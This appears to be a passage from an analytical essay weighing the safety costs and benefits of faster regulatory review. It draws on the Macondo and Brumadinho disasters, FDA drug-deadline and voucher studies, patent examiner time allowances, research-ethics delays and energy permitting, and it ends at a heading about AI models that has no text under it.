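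Even a correct environmental review would not have stopped the blowout. A presidential commission later traced it to mistakes by BP and its contractors, including a failed cement job and a misread pressure test. Environmental reviewers don't inspect cement, but they could have reduced the damage, for example by insisting that BP have equipment ready to close the well. In 2000 the agency was already considering a rule that would require companies to show they could get a rig for this work.

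The drilling permits dealt more with engineering problems, and the agency issued them very quickly. It took nine days to approve BP's first application and four to approve a revised one. It approved the last two on the day BP submitted them, the final one five days before the explosion. The changes may have been small enough to check in an hour, and the dates do not show how closely anyone looked. But if faster review made Macondo less safe, it more likely did so through these permits than through the environmental exclusion.

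The conclusions in the official reports were more cautious than the headlines. Alexander concluded that the agency appeared to have followed its own procedures, although no court had tested whether those procedures were lawful. The White House review recommended reviewing each deepwater well carefully, but did not judge whether the analyses were good enough. The agency stopped using the exclusion for exploration plans while it reconsidered.

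### The dam at Brumadinho

On January 25, 2019, a mining waste dam collapsed near Brumadinho in Brazil and killed 270 people. Six weeks earlier, the state of Minas Gerais had allowed the mine's owner, Vale, to expand it. Officials had moved the expansion to a lower risk class, which let them combine licensing stages that normally follow one another. The quick approval looked like an obvious cause, as with Macondo.

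But the dam was already dangerous. It had stopped receiving waste about three years before. Its builders had raised it in stages, resting each new wall partly on the waste behind the last one. A panel of engineers later found that this wet, loose material had suddenly begun to behave like a liquid. Rejecting the expansion, or reviewing it for another two years, would have left the dam standing above the offices and canteen.

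Dam-safety inspection was supposed to catch this but failed. In 2018 auditors from the German company TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable even though their own calculations gave a safety factor of 1.09, and experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. Vale was paying the auditors, so the case resembles the ethics boards that compete for customers more than a hurried review.

The expansion licence was still a missed opportunity to ask whether the dam was stable. The plans included digging up and reprocessing the waste in it, so a thorough reviewer had good reason to ask. The reviewer would probably have received the auditors' certificate in reply.

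Brazil has since made licensing faster. President Lula signed a general licensing law in August 2025 but vetoed 63 provisions, most of which Congress restored in November. The law took effect in February 2026, and opponents have challenged it in the Supreme Court. Under it, developers of many small and medium-sized projects can get a licence by declaring that they will meet standard conditions. Projects the government considers strategic go through a special procedure with a 12-month limit. Safety under the self-declared licences will depend mainly on whether officials put projects in the right risk class and check the declarations afterwards.

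### Disasters and the approvals nobody remembers

We can learn almost nothing from Macondo and Brumadinho about whether quick approvals are more dangerous than slow ones. These two quick approvals are famous because disasters followed. The Forest Service alone made about 28,000 decisions under exclusions between 2005 and 2018, and hardly anyone has heard of any of them.

However, a long record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a route can be harmless more than 99.9% of the time and still do a great deal of damage on average. Of the 3,754 deepwater wells in the Gulf, only Macondo caused a spill on this scale, but its oil averages about 1,100 barrels per well when spread over all of them.

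Counting disasters won't settle the matter either. Suppose the slow route leads to one such spill in 3,754 wells and the fast route doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need nearly 90,000 wells on each route, which is more than 20 times the total that companies had drilled in the Gulf's deep water by 2010.

It is more practical to compare something that every project produces, such as acres of road, litres of spilled fuel or the number of protective conditions. Capone and Ruple came close to a clear result with only 159 decisions. Someone would also have to visit the finished projects on both routes, equally often and with the same checklist. This is rare now. Larsen, Kørnøv and Christensen (2018) note that Danish infrastructure projects get very limited follow-up, even though they can do serious harm to nature. In the US, *Comparing Actual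 Environmental Impacts of Projects with Predicted NEPA Environmental Impacts*, a research proposal from AASHTO, the association of state transport departments, would examine whether the finished project matches the one reviewed.

The projects on the two routes also need to be equally risky to begin with. The Wyoming exclusion could provide such projects, because it requires a plan or earlier review less than five years old. Wells drilled shortly before and after that limit would share a field, geology and often an owner, but only the earlier ones could use the fast route. If the earlier wells disturbed much more land, the route would be the most likely reason. Researchers would have to check that companies had not rushed their worst projects through before the deadline. They should also count the wells that companies redesigned or abandoned when the fast route closed, since the slower review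 may have most of its effect on those wells.

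## Do deadlines and overloaded reviewers let more mistakes through?

Drug approval offers the closest test of whether hurried reviewers miss more. The FDA has a target date for each application and risks losing money if it misses too many, so researchers can tell which decisions it made under pressure. They can also see which approvals went wrong, because a drug that turns out to be dangerous gets a stronger warning or leaves the market.

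### Deadlines and extra staff in one law

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and patients and companies complained that it was too slow. In 1992, the Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the agency charge companies for reviews. In return, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of applications within a set time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, which could be a real improvement over existing treatment. For standard drugs it was 12 months, and from 1997 it was 10. The fees now provide more than half of the drug review budget, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026).

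The law could therefore affect safety in two opposite ways. Its fees paid for more reviewers, who can shorten the queue without reading any less. Its deadlines put pressure on reviewers to finish any remaining work as the date approaches.

*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the law later received a new black-box warning (the strongest kind on a US drug label) or left the market, compared with 21.2 before it. The study followed drugs for up to 16 years but could not establish that the law caused the increase. Methods for detecting side effects improved over the period, which would raise the later figure even if the reviews were equally good.

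### Approvals just before the deadline

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) looked only at drugs approved under the FDA's review deadlines. It compared those the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with those it approved at any other time. In the paper's first version, 14% of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had a severe safety problem, meaning a black-box warning or a withdrawal, against 3% of the others.

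The FDA objected that the study's data contained errors. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings, but replied that "a whole bunch" of them were missing from the FDA's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% for the 88 deadline drugs and 5% for the 226 others. The correction reduced the deadline drugs' rate from almost five times that of the others to three times.

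Those percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. A gap that large between the percentages would rarely arise by chance, but so few drugs are involved that a dispute over four or five warnings mattered. If four of the 13 had been wrongly counted as unsafe, the difference would no longer be statistically significant by the usual standard.

In a larger 2012 study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues first checked whether deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of the review, they estimated the rate at which the agency approved the drugs still waiting. For priority drugs under the six-month limit, that rate was eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. It was still high in the seventh month, but by the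 eighth it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak.

The timing of standard drug approvals is better evidence that the deadline itself caused the rush. Before 1993, neither the tenth nor the twelfth month of review stood out. Under the 12-month limit, approvals peaked in the twelfth month. When the limit moved to 10 months, the peak moved to the tenth, although the drop in the following month was too small to be statistically significant.

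The study then followed 337 drugs from the deadline years and compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with the others. It adjusted for each drug's target disease and priority status, the number of existing drugs for that disease, the company's record of approvals and the year of submission. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for deadline drugs | 95% range |
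|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety | 6.92 | 1.5 to 32 |
| A dosage form discontinued | 1.54 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Deadline drugs also had about 1.7 times as many safety alerts. The first two ratios compare odds, although the study's text describes them as differences in probability, so the actual differences in probability are slightly smaller. If 5% of other drugs get a new black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 means that 14.7% of deadline drugs do, or 2.9 times the rate.

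The ranges are wide because withdrawals and warnings are rare, so the data fit a modest increase in withdrawals almost as well as a very large one. This study also does not independently confirm the 2008 result, because the two studies share an author and most of their drugs.

### Why studies of review speed disagree

Two 2008 studies by economists examined more broadly whether drugs with shorter reviews are more dangerous, and their results conflict. Grabowski and Wang's *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* found no significant link between review time and serious adverse events. Olson's *The Risk We Bear* found that faster reviews were associated with more of these events.

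Both relied on reports of side effects, which depend on how many people take a drug and whether their doctors report problems. Quick reviews also go disproportionately to drugs for serious illnesses, whose patients are more likely to be hospitalised or die whatever they take. The result therefore depends on how a study adjusts for differences between patients. The same problem affects a finding by Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim that the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026) cites against faster review. Drugs that came through the FDA's expedited programmes had a 38% higher rate of safety changes to their labels, but those programmes are for serious conditions and sometimes accept earlier, more limited evidence.

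Even a perfect study of average review time could miss a deadline effect. Suppose the FDA approves 100 drugs well before a deadline, 100 just before it and 100 after it, and 5, 15 and 5 turn out to be unsafe. The early and late approvals are equally safe, so the study would find no overall relationship between review time and safety, but a study of the deadline would find that drugs approved just before it were three times as likely to be unsafe as the others.

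Grabowski and Wang could therefore be right that faster review did no harm on average, and Carpenter and colleagues could be right that the last-minute approvals did. We would expect both results if the extra staff shortened the wait for all applications while the deadline cut short the examination of a minority. Olson's result is harder to reconcile with this explanation, unless the quickest reviews were also rushed or her adjustments didn't fully account for differences between patients.

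### What else could explain the deadline effect

Difficulty alone doesn't explain why drugs approved near the deadline had more problems. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so if difficulty were the only cause, the drugs approved latest would have been the most dangerous. Those drugs are in the comparison group, which had fewer problems.

A subtler version of this objection still applies. The FDA can meet its deadline by refusing a drug, which sends the work back to the company. By the time the FDA approves that drug, the drug may have better data or a more careful label. The study would then be comparing borderline drugs that the agency approved in time with borderline drugs that it first sent back. The result would still suggest that some of the first group needed more work, but the benefit would come from the company's extra evidence as well as the reviewers' extra time.

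Carpenter and colleagues also matched deadline drugs with similar drugs approved at other times, and with drugs approved at the same point in the review before deadlines existed. The association remained, though its size varied with the method. But matching can only account for recorded differences, so it would miss any private doubts that led reviewers to postpone decisions on certain drugs to the last month.

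Reviewers who are short of time might skip outside advice and rush the drug's label. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to consult outside advisers and were rushing to finish labels at the end of reviews. Carpenter and colleagues found that advisory committees reviewed a smaller share of drugs after the deadlines came in. Drugs approved just before the deadline were also less likely than others to have gone to a committee, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two models.

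If rushed reviews leave warnings off the label, part of the effect is less alarming. The drug may have deserved approval, and the FDA later adds a warning it should have had from the start. Patients who took the drug in the meantime did so without that warning, which is a real harm, but a longer review would not have kept the drug off the market. Missing warnings can't explain why some drugs were withdrawn.

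These results apply best to other reviews in which missing a deadline has consequences for someone. Courts can enforce the two-year limit on environmental impact statements, so it would be worth checking whether agencies now finish an unusual number of them in the twenty-fourth month and whether those statements contain fewer conditions. An ethics board usually loses nothing by holding a file until its next meeting, though a commercial board might lose a client.

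### Drug reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, a much more drastic acceleration that promised selected drugs a decision in one or two months instead of the usual six to ten. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for awarding one, including unmet medical need, lower prices and moving manufacturing to the United States. Approval standards stay the same. The agency's scientists make a recommendation and discuss it with a panel of senior officials, and then the part of the agency responsible for the product decides.

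By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, some at least eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency had quietly stopped the programme after Commissioner Marty Makary left in May. The health department says the programme is still running.

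#### How short were the reviews?

CSPI, which opposes the programme, calculated that the first seven approvals came an average of 102 days after the FDA announced each drug's voucher. That average is a poor measure of how long the reviews took, because a drug's voucher and application can come at quite different times. The FDA approved one cancer drug, Bizengri, three days after its voucher, so it must have done almost all of the review beforehand.

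The weight-loss pill Foundayo is a clearer example. The FDA's approval letter says the agency received Eli Lilly's application on January 20, 2026, and it approved the pill 71 days later, on April 1. FDA's *Action marks the fastest approval of an NME since 2002* (2026) counts only 50 days because it starts from filing, when the agency accepts an application as complete. It says the approval came 294 days before the normal deadline and attributes the speed to "cutting idle time" and constant contact with the company.

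Some of the work was probably done before either date. Companies with vouchers submit parts of their applications in advance, and the FDA aims for about 60 days of preparation before the formal submission. On January 15, five days before the agency officially received the Foundayo application, Reuters reported from internal documents that the approval process for the pill had already begun. The FDA has not published how many hours its staff spent on the review, so we cannot tell how much of the time saved came from less waiting and how much from a shorter examination.

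The approval also shows how waiting can be useful even when nobody is examining anything, because new evidence can arrive. The FDA's letter required Lilly to finish a trial then under way and report any heart attacks, strokes and liver damage. That report was due in July 2026, three months after the approval. Under the normal timetable, the FDA's deadline for deciding would have been January 2027, so reviewers could have read the report first.

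The early approval seems to have turned out well on this point. In September, Eli Lilly's *Lilly's oral GLP-1, Foundayo (orforglipron), demonstrated cardiovascular safety alongside sustained A1C reduction* (2026) reported reassuring heart results from the trial. If the results had been bad, patients would by then have been taking the pill for up to six months. An ordinary review would still have ended too early to answer the letter's other long-term questions. Its study of a rare thyroid cancer, for example, is due to report in 2043.

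#### When reviewers took longer

FDA staff have extended some voucher reviews. According to Reuters, they had planned to decide by November 21, 2025 whether more patients could use Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield, but postponed the decision after a death they considered related to treatment. They also delayed bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, by two weeks, partly because of doubts about how its trials measured benefit. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the delays "a very good sign".

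The FDA then rejected bitopertin, so the fast route can still end in a refusal. The drug lowered blood levels of the substance that causes the disease, but the agency did not think the trials had linked that change to a benefit for patients, according to Tablets & Capsules' *FDA Issues CRL for Disc Rare Disease Drug, Despite National Priority Voucher*.

Tzield's later delays had a different cause. Reuters' *Sanofi asks to pull diabetes drug out of FDA voucher program* (2026) cites a report that the head of the FDA's drug centre disagreed with her staff's decision to approve it. The approval came nearly two months after a second target date in April (Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi, once on FDA course for speedy approval, gains late expansion*). The extra weeks made the review longer, but there is no sign that anyone used them to look for side effects.

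In principle, a target that staff can extend is less dangerous than a deadline with a penalty, but pressure may also come from elsewhere. The vouchers were the commissioner's own project, and by CSPI's count, ten of the 22 went to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House. Peter Stein, the former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA*).

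#### What the vouchers cost other applicants

Janet Woodcock, a former deputy head of the FDA, told Bloomberg Law that the programme probably penalises "all other applications that are before the agency". CSPI cites news reports that the dermatology division had to work only on bitopertin for a time, and still needed longer. This presumably delayed any other skin drugs waiting for review in that division.

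The agency had little spare capacity to absorb this. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes it as still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025. By the queueing formula in the first section, if a division at 90% utilisation loses one-twentieth of its capacity to an urgent project, the average wait for everything else roughly doubles. If the remaining reviewers then hurry to meet their own deadlines, the harm could show up in drugs that never had a voucher, and a study of only the 22 voucher drugs would miss it.

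#### Too few drugs to judge

Twelve approvals are too few to show whether the vouchers reduced safety. Even if 15% of hurried drugs had severe problems, as in the corrected 2008 figures, there would be a 14% chance that none of the 12 did. Distinguishing a 15% rate from a 5% rate with reasonable confidence would take about 140 drugs in each group, and several years for the problems to appear. Several of the vouchers were also for new uses or versions of drugs already on sale, such as a higher dose of Wegovy, and these should cause fewer unexpected problems than a new molecule.

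The programme's most criticised feature, giving vouchers to companies willing to lower prices or move a factory, could have made it a good experiment. That willingness has little to do with whether a company's drug damages the liver. If the FDA had awarded vouchers to a few hundred drugs mainly on such grounds, researchers could have compared them with similar drugs on the normal timetable and been fairly sure that the vouchers had not gone to the riskiest ones.

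### The same examiner with fewer hours

There is much more data on patent examination. Patent examiners search earlier patents and publications, known as prior art, to decide whether an invention is new and whether it would have been obvious to a specialist. A wrongly granted patent can burden competitors but doesn't usually injure anyone. Patent examination is still useful for studying time pressure because the US Patent Office sets how many hours each examiner should spend on an application and reduces them with each promotion.

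Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through their careers. Each promotion cuts the time an examiner is allotted per application by roughly 10 to 15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner at pay grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours, and one at GS-14 gets 23.4. For simple tools, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2 between the same grades.

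As patent examiners were promoted and given less time per application, they searched less, made fewer rejections for obviousness (which take the most time) and granted more patents. Promotion from grade GS-7 to GS-14 raised an examiner's grant rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, after allowing for years of experience. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7.

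Earlier work had found that senior examiners grant more patents, possibly because the strict ones had left. Following the same examiners over time rules out that explanation. Supervisors also assign applications within a technical group more or less at random, so promoted examiners do not simply receive better inventions. Growing experience does not seem to be the cause either. In some of the analyses, examiners became stricter with each additional year, then granted sharply more patents when a promotion cut the time they had for each application.

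Promotion to the top grades cuts examiners' review time and also lets them sign off their own decisions, so a rise in grants there could come from weaker supervision. Lower promotions cut review time without changing who signs off, so the study uses them to separate out the effect of having less time.

#### Were the extra patents mistakes?

The data show that patent examiners with less time approve applications more often. Frakes and Wasserman count the additional patents as errors because they assume that examiners usually decide correctly when they have enough time. But the errors could instead be refusals, if junior examiners, who get more time, use it to find weak reasons for rejecting good inventions.

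Two further results favour the first reading. Owners were generally less likely to pay to renew patents granted after a promotion, and later patents were less likely to cite them, which suggests that the additional patents were worth less. But neither result measures validity directly. An owner might let a valid patent lapse because it is commercially useless, or renew an invalid one to threaten competitors.

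The reported increases imply that examiners at GS-7 grant about 68% of applications and refuse 32%. Halving their hours lowers the refusal rate by 9 to 19 percentage points, which eliminates between 28% and 59% of refusals. On the detection curve from the first section, halving the examination can lose at most half of what reviewers would have found, because the second half is never more productive than the first. If the high estimate is right, examiners under pressure may be doing something besides stopping early, such as giving up on obviousness rejections that they can't finish in the time left.

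#### What happens when time runs out

US law presumes that a patent application deserves approval, and an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant it. Examiners with less time to find a reason therefore grant more applications. A drug company, by contrast, has to give the FDA substantial evidence that its drug works, and a reviewer who is still unsure can refuse. Overloaded patent examiners will mostly let through bad applications, but overloaded drug reviewers may also hold up good ones.

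On paper, ethics boards are closer to the FDA, but in practice many behave more like the Patent Office. Members expect to approve nearly everything, and anyone who objects has to explain why to colleagues who want to move on to the next file. If a board has three minutes per protocol, it is likely to approve protocols that nobody has had time to question.

A board is somewhat better protected against mistakes than a single examiner because it has several readers, but only if they aren't all overloaded in the same month. The patent study also measured a permanent cut in hours, so its findings apply less to a board that is overloaded for a few weeks each spring and can catch up in the summer.

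### Why rare flaws are easy to miss

Even with plenty of time, people are worse at finding things they seldom see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rare, the volunteers learned that the answer was nearly always no and gave up sooner.

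Doctors also miss more cancers when cancer is rare among the images they read. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

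Telling people to be careful is probably not enough. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of making volunteers more willing to report a rare target, and most failed. The volunteers could still tell targets from clutter as well as before, but they needed more evidence to report one. A short burst of practice with common targets and immediate feedback did work, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again.

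Some misses may happen because people press the wrong key. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, let volunteers correct their last answer, the tendency to miss rare targets largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder pictures, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

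The percentages should not be applied to committees, because reviewing a protocol is very different from glancing at a picture. A board member has hours or days, can ask questions, and is looking for many possible problems, some of which no one has seen before. But board members may well develop the same habit, because someone who has approved 200 harmless studies has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

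If reviewers become less alert when flaws are rare, triage has a hidden drawback. Sending the risky files to a separate group leaves the people on the short route with even fewer flaws to find, so they will be less alert when a dangerous study reaches them by mistake. The group with the risky files should become more alert, which would partly offset this.

Planting flawed test files would raise the share of flawed files that reviewers see, but it would add a lot of delay. A board that gets 100 real files a year, two of them seriously flawed, would need about nine planted ones to bring the share up to 10%. If Wolfe's percentages did apply, the board would then catch roughly one more real flaw every four years. The extra files would also raise a board's utilisation from 90% to 98%, which by the queueing formula makes the average wait more than five times as long. Members could instead spend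 an afternoon practising on old protocols with known flaws and getting the answers straight afterwards, which is closer to what worked in the laboratory.

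## When does delay itself do harm?

Delay can cause the kind of harm that reviews exist to prevent. A trial waiting for approval may be testing a treatment that saves lives, and a wind farm waiting for a permit may replace coal power. Several researchers have tried to estimate this harm, and their estimates depend heavily on what they assume about the delayed trial or project.

### Lives lost to a late trial

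Simon Whitney, a doctor and lawyer in Texas, and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan proposed a way to estimate how many people die because a medical study finishes late. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, sets out their calculation, which in general form is

lives lost = eligible patients per month × fall in the death rate × months of delay × rise in use.

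The last term is there because some patients already get the treatment before the study and others never get it afterwards.

Their example is ISIS-2, a trial in the 1980s that gave aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug to people with suspected heart attacks. British doctors could enrol a patient after a brief conversation, while American patients had to sign a form of 1,750 words. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States about 400. Whitney and Schneider worked out that the trial would have ended eight months sooner if the US had recruited as many patients per month as Britain. About 19,633 Americans a month were eligible, the treatment lowered their death rate by 5.6 percentage points, and its use rose by 75 points:

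19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 ≈ 6,600.

Their own total, 6,538, uses the death rate before rounding.

Hunter objects that at least some of the eight months, and perhaps most, came from asking patients for proper consent, which researchers owe them whether or not a board requires it. Time spent in review is a fairer measure of the delay that boards cause. Review in New South Wales averaged 77 days in 2012, and Hunter calculates that a delay of that length to a trial like ISIS-2 would lead to 2,087 deaths. Researchers had the file for 32 of those days, so the committees' 45 days account for about 1,200 of the deaths.

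ISIS-2 was also an exceptional trial, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledge. Many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and delaying those causes no deaths. If one trial in a hundred had a result this large and the rest had no effect on death rates, a month's delay would cause an average of about 8 deaths per trial instead of about 800, which is still a lot for one month. The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented, and the average changes in proportion to it.

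Hunter's main objection is that the calculation looks at single studies instead of researchers' total output. Hunter argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so delay hardly reduces the total amount of research. That is probably true, but every result still arrives late. David Christie and colleagues estimated the deaths caused by such a lag in Australia, where about 36,000 people a year died of cancer and improving survival prevented roughly 360 more deaths each year than the year before. If all of that progress arrives two months late, about 60 people die each year who would otherwise have lived. This figure is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it assumes all the progress came from research that Australian committees had delayed.

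Whitney similarly argues that delaying the trial of oxygen levels for premature infants left doctors knowing less about how to keep these babies from going blind or dying. But the trial's consent form left out the risk of death, so the trial needed a better review as well as a quicker one.

### The checklist that needed permission

Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University led a programme to reduce infections in more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan. Staff followed five steps for catheters in large veins, including washing their hands, disinfecting the skin and removing catheters the patient no longer needed. The infection rate fell by 66%, according to American Medical News (2008). In an article quoted by Health Beat (2007), the surgeon Atul Gawande wrote that the programme had saved more than 1,500 lives in 18 months.

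An ethics board at Johns Hopkins had classed the project as exempt. After a complaint, the Office for Human Research Protections (2007), which enforces the federal rules, decided that the project was research on both patients and staff and had needed a board's approval and informed consent. The university told Pronovost to suspend it.

ECRI's *Michigan’s Focus on ICU Patient Safety Achieves Success* (2008) reports that Michigan hospitals paused some data collection, but that the ruling did not affect the safety practices themselves. Gawande made a broader accusation, that the office had shut the programme down and stopped its extension to New Jersey and Rhode Island. Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan* prints both his accusation and the office's reply.

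The Office for Human Research Protections (2008) closed the case 100 days after its November letter. By Gawande's figure, the programme was saving about 83 lives a month, so the pause would have caused about 275 deaths if every hospital had dropped the five steps and infections had returned at once. The hospitals kept using the steps, so the actual number in Michigan was probably a small fraction of that.

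Any larger loss would have been in other states. In April 2008 Pronovost asked whether hospitals there could adopt the programme, and the Office for Human Research Protections (2008) answered on July 30 that this didn't need a board's approval. How much those months mattered depends on how well the programme works elsewhere. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that a randomised trial in other US hospitals found a benefit. In England, however, infections fell just as fast in units still waiting to join a similar programme as in units already taking part, so a delay there may have done very little harm.

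The office also conceded that the original research would probably have qualified for expedited review and a waiver of consent. The Hospitalist noted that the office had not significantly changed its policy. According to the office's July letter, a hospital may introduce a checklist without review if it only wants better care, but it may need a board's approval to introduce the same checklist to find out whether it works. This gives hospitals a reason to change how they treat patients without measuring the results.

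### Life-years gained and lost through faster drug approval

The 1992 law that gave the FDA fees and deadlines brought many drugs to patients sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that this earlier access was worth the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They also estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000 life-years. They called this figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs.

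On those figures, the gain from faster review is at least 2.5 times the loss. But Philipson and colleagues derived the gain from drug sales, not from a count of patients who lived longer. They estimated an economic benefit of $14 billion to $31 billion and converted it into life-years, evidently at $100,000 each. Drug companies received $7 billion to $11 billion of that benefit. Converting only the consumers' share at the same rate gives 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which is still more than the stated loss.

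The estimate of the loss is less reliable than the estimate of the gain, because it relies on side effects that patients, doctors and companies chose to report to the FDA, and most go unreported. For Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it caused heart attacks, those reports included 1,349 deaths. David Graham and colleagues instead compared the medical records of Californian patients and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationally. If 44% were fatal and each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, as critics of the original estimate calculate, the loss from Vioxx is at least 627,000 life-years. That is 11 times the supposed upper bound on the loss from all the withdrawn drugs together, and twice the largest estimate of the gain. An FDA official, Sandra Kweder, objected that these were "not real deaths" and came from a model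 built on assumptions.

Whether the law did more good than harm then depends on whether a slower review would have stopped Vioxx, which nobody knows. The expected loss equals the lowest estimate of the gain if the chance of stopping it was 22%, and the highest estimate if the chance was 49%. Drugs approved just before a deadline have a higher rate of safety problems, which is a reason not to assume that the chance was zero.

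Bioethics Today's *The value of lives lost and extended* raises a different objection, that faster approval trades one group's years of life for another's. Slower approval also makes this trade, because the patients who die waiting for a good drug are different people from those spared a bad one.

Vioxx also shows why the argument about late trials doesn't fully apply to releasing a product. A flawed trial injures at most the people enrolled in it, while a successful one can help millions, so the harm from delaying a trial can be much larger than the harm from a flawed one. But once a drug is on sale, its harms spread as widely as its benefits.

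### A wind farm and a coal plant

ENR's *Delayed Fed OK of Big US Offshore Wind Farm Puts Power Start* reports that the US Bureau of Ocean Energy Management postponed the impact statement for Vineyard Wind, a wind farm off Massachusetts, from August 2019 to December 2020. The bureau wanted the statement to include the cumulative effects of other planned wind farms. The consultation on historic sites did not end until May 7, 2021, according to the Federal Permitting Dashboard. The developer expected the wind farm to save over 1.6 million tons of carbon emissions a year (Associated Press, 2019). If the 16-month postponement delayed the opening by the same amount, the lost savings were about 2.1 million tons.

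Only the delay in that calculation was measured, and the carbon saving is the company's forecast. Measured benefits can turn out much smaller than expected. New York's toll on driving into central Manhattan had to go through a federal environmental review before it began in January 2025. E&E News' *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* describes a study of the first six months that found a clear fall in fine particles. But New York City Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (2026), which used a full year of data, found no significant effect on air pollution, as the federal review had predicted. The toll did reduce congestion, so postponing it still did harm, though perhaps not to air quality.

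Delay helped stop a coal plant at Holcomb, Kansas. Power Magazine's *Sunflower Finally Scraps Plans for 895-MW Kansas Coal Plant* traces the project from its first permit application in August 2005. The state refused the permit in 2007 because of the plant's carbon emissions, then granted one for a smaller plant in 2010. A court overturned that permit in 2013, and the state issued another in 2014. Separately, a federal court required an impact statement before a federal agency could approve anything for the project (Power Magazine's *D.C. Court Dismisses Sunflower Appeal of Suit Delaying Holcomb Plant*). The state's highest court upheld the new permit in 2017, but by then gas was cheaper and wind power had matured, and the developers dropped the project in January 2020.

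The plant would have emitted nearly 7 million tons of carbon a year, according to Sierra Club's *Sunflower and Tri-State Cancel Holcomb Coal Plant Expansion* (2020). Sierra Club had sued to stop the plant, and the group's figure ignores emissions from whatever generated the power instead. Taken at face value, the figure means that each year without the plant avoided more than four times as much carbon as Vineyard Wind would save in a year. The dispute lasted until the plant no longer made economic sense, so no reviewer had to conclude that it was a bad idea. The same kind of dispute could have ended a wind farm project just as easily.

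Whether delay helps the environment overall therefore depends on which projects are delayed. In *Clean Power Delayed* (2025), the research institute Resources for the Future modelled a slowdown in building US power plants, most of which would use sources cleaner than coal. In the model, pollution from the older plants that ran instead caused about 540 extra deaths in 2032. The estimate covers delay from every cause, and environmental review may be a minor one. The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* reports that only 5% of wind and solar projects between 2010 and 2021 needed a full impact statement, and that surveyed developers blamed environmental regulations for delays in fewer than 15% of projects. Opponents can delay power lines more than reviewers do. A ballot measure and lawsuits added about two years and more than $500 million to the construction of a line carrying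 Canadian power through Maine (S&P Global, 2025).

### When waiting is worth it

Waiting is worthwhile when someone learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Suppose a product brings one unit of benefit a month and has a 2% chance of a hidden fault, and another month of testing would find half of such faults. If the fault would do 200 units of irreversible damage, the extra month of testing would prevent 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 units of damage on average, while losing one unit of benefit. If the maker could spot the fault in use and recall the product after 10 units of damage, testing would prevent only 0.1 units on average, and it would be better to release at once. A month spent in a queue would lose the same unit of benefit without finding any faults.

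The loss from a delayed benefit can be as permanent as harm, though people often assume it can be made up later. Someone with mild arthritis loses little by starting a new painkiller next year. But a patient who died of a heart attack while the ISIS-2 trial was still recruiting lost as much as someone killed by Vioxx.

### What waiting costs when the product is an AI model

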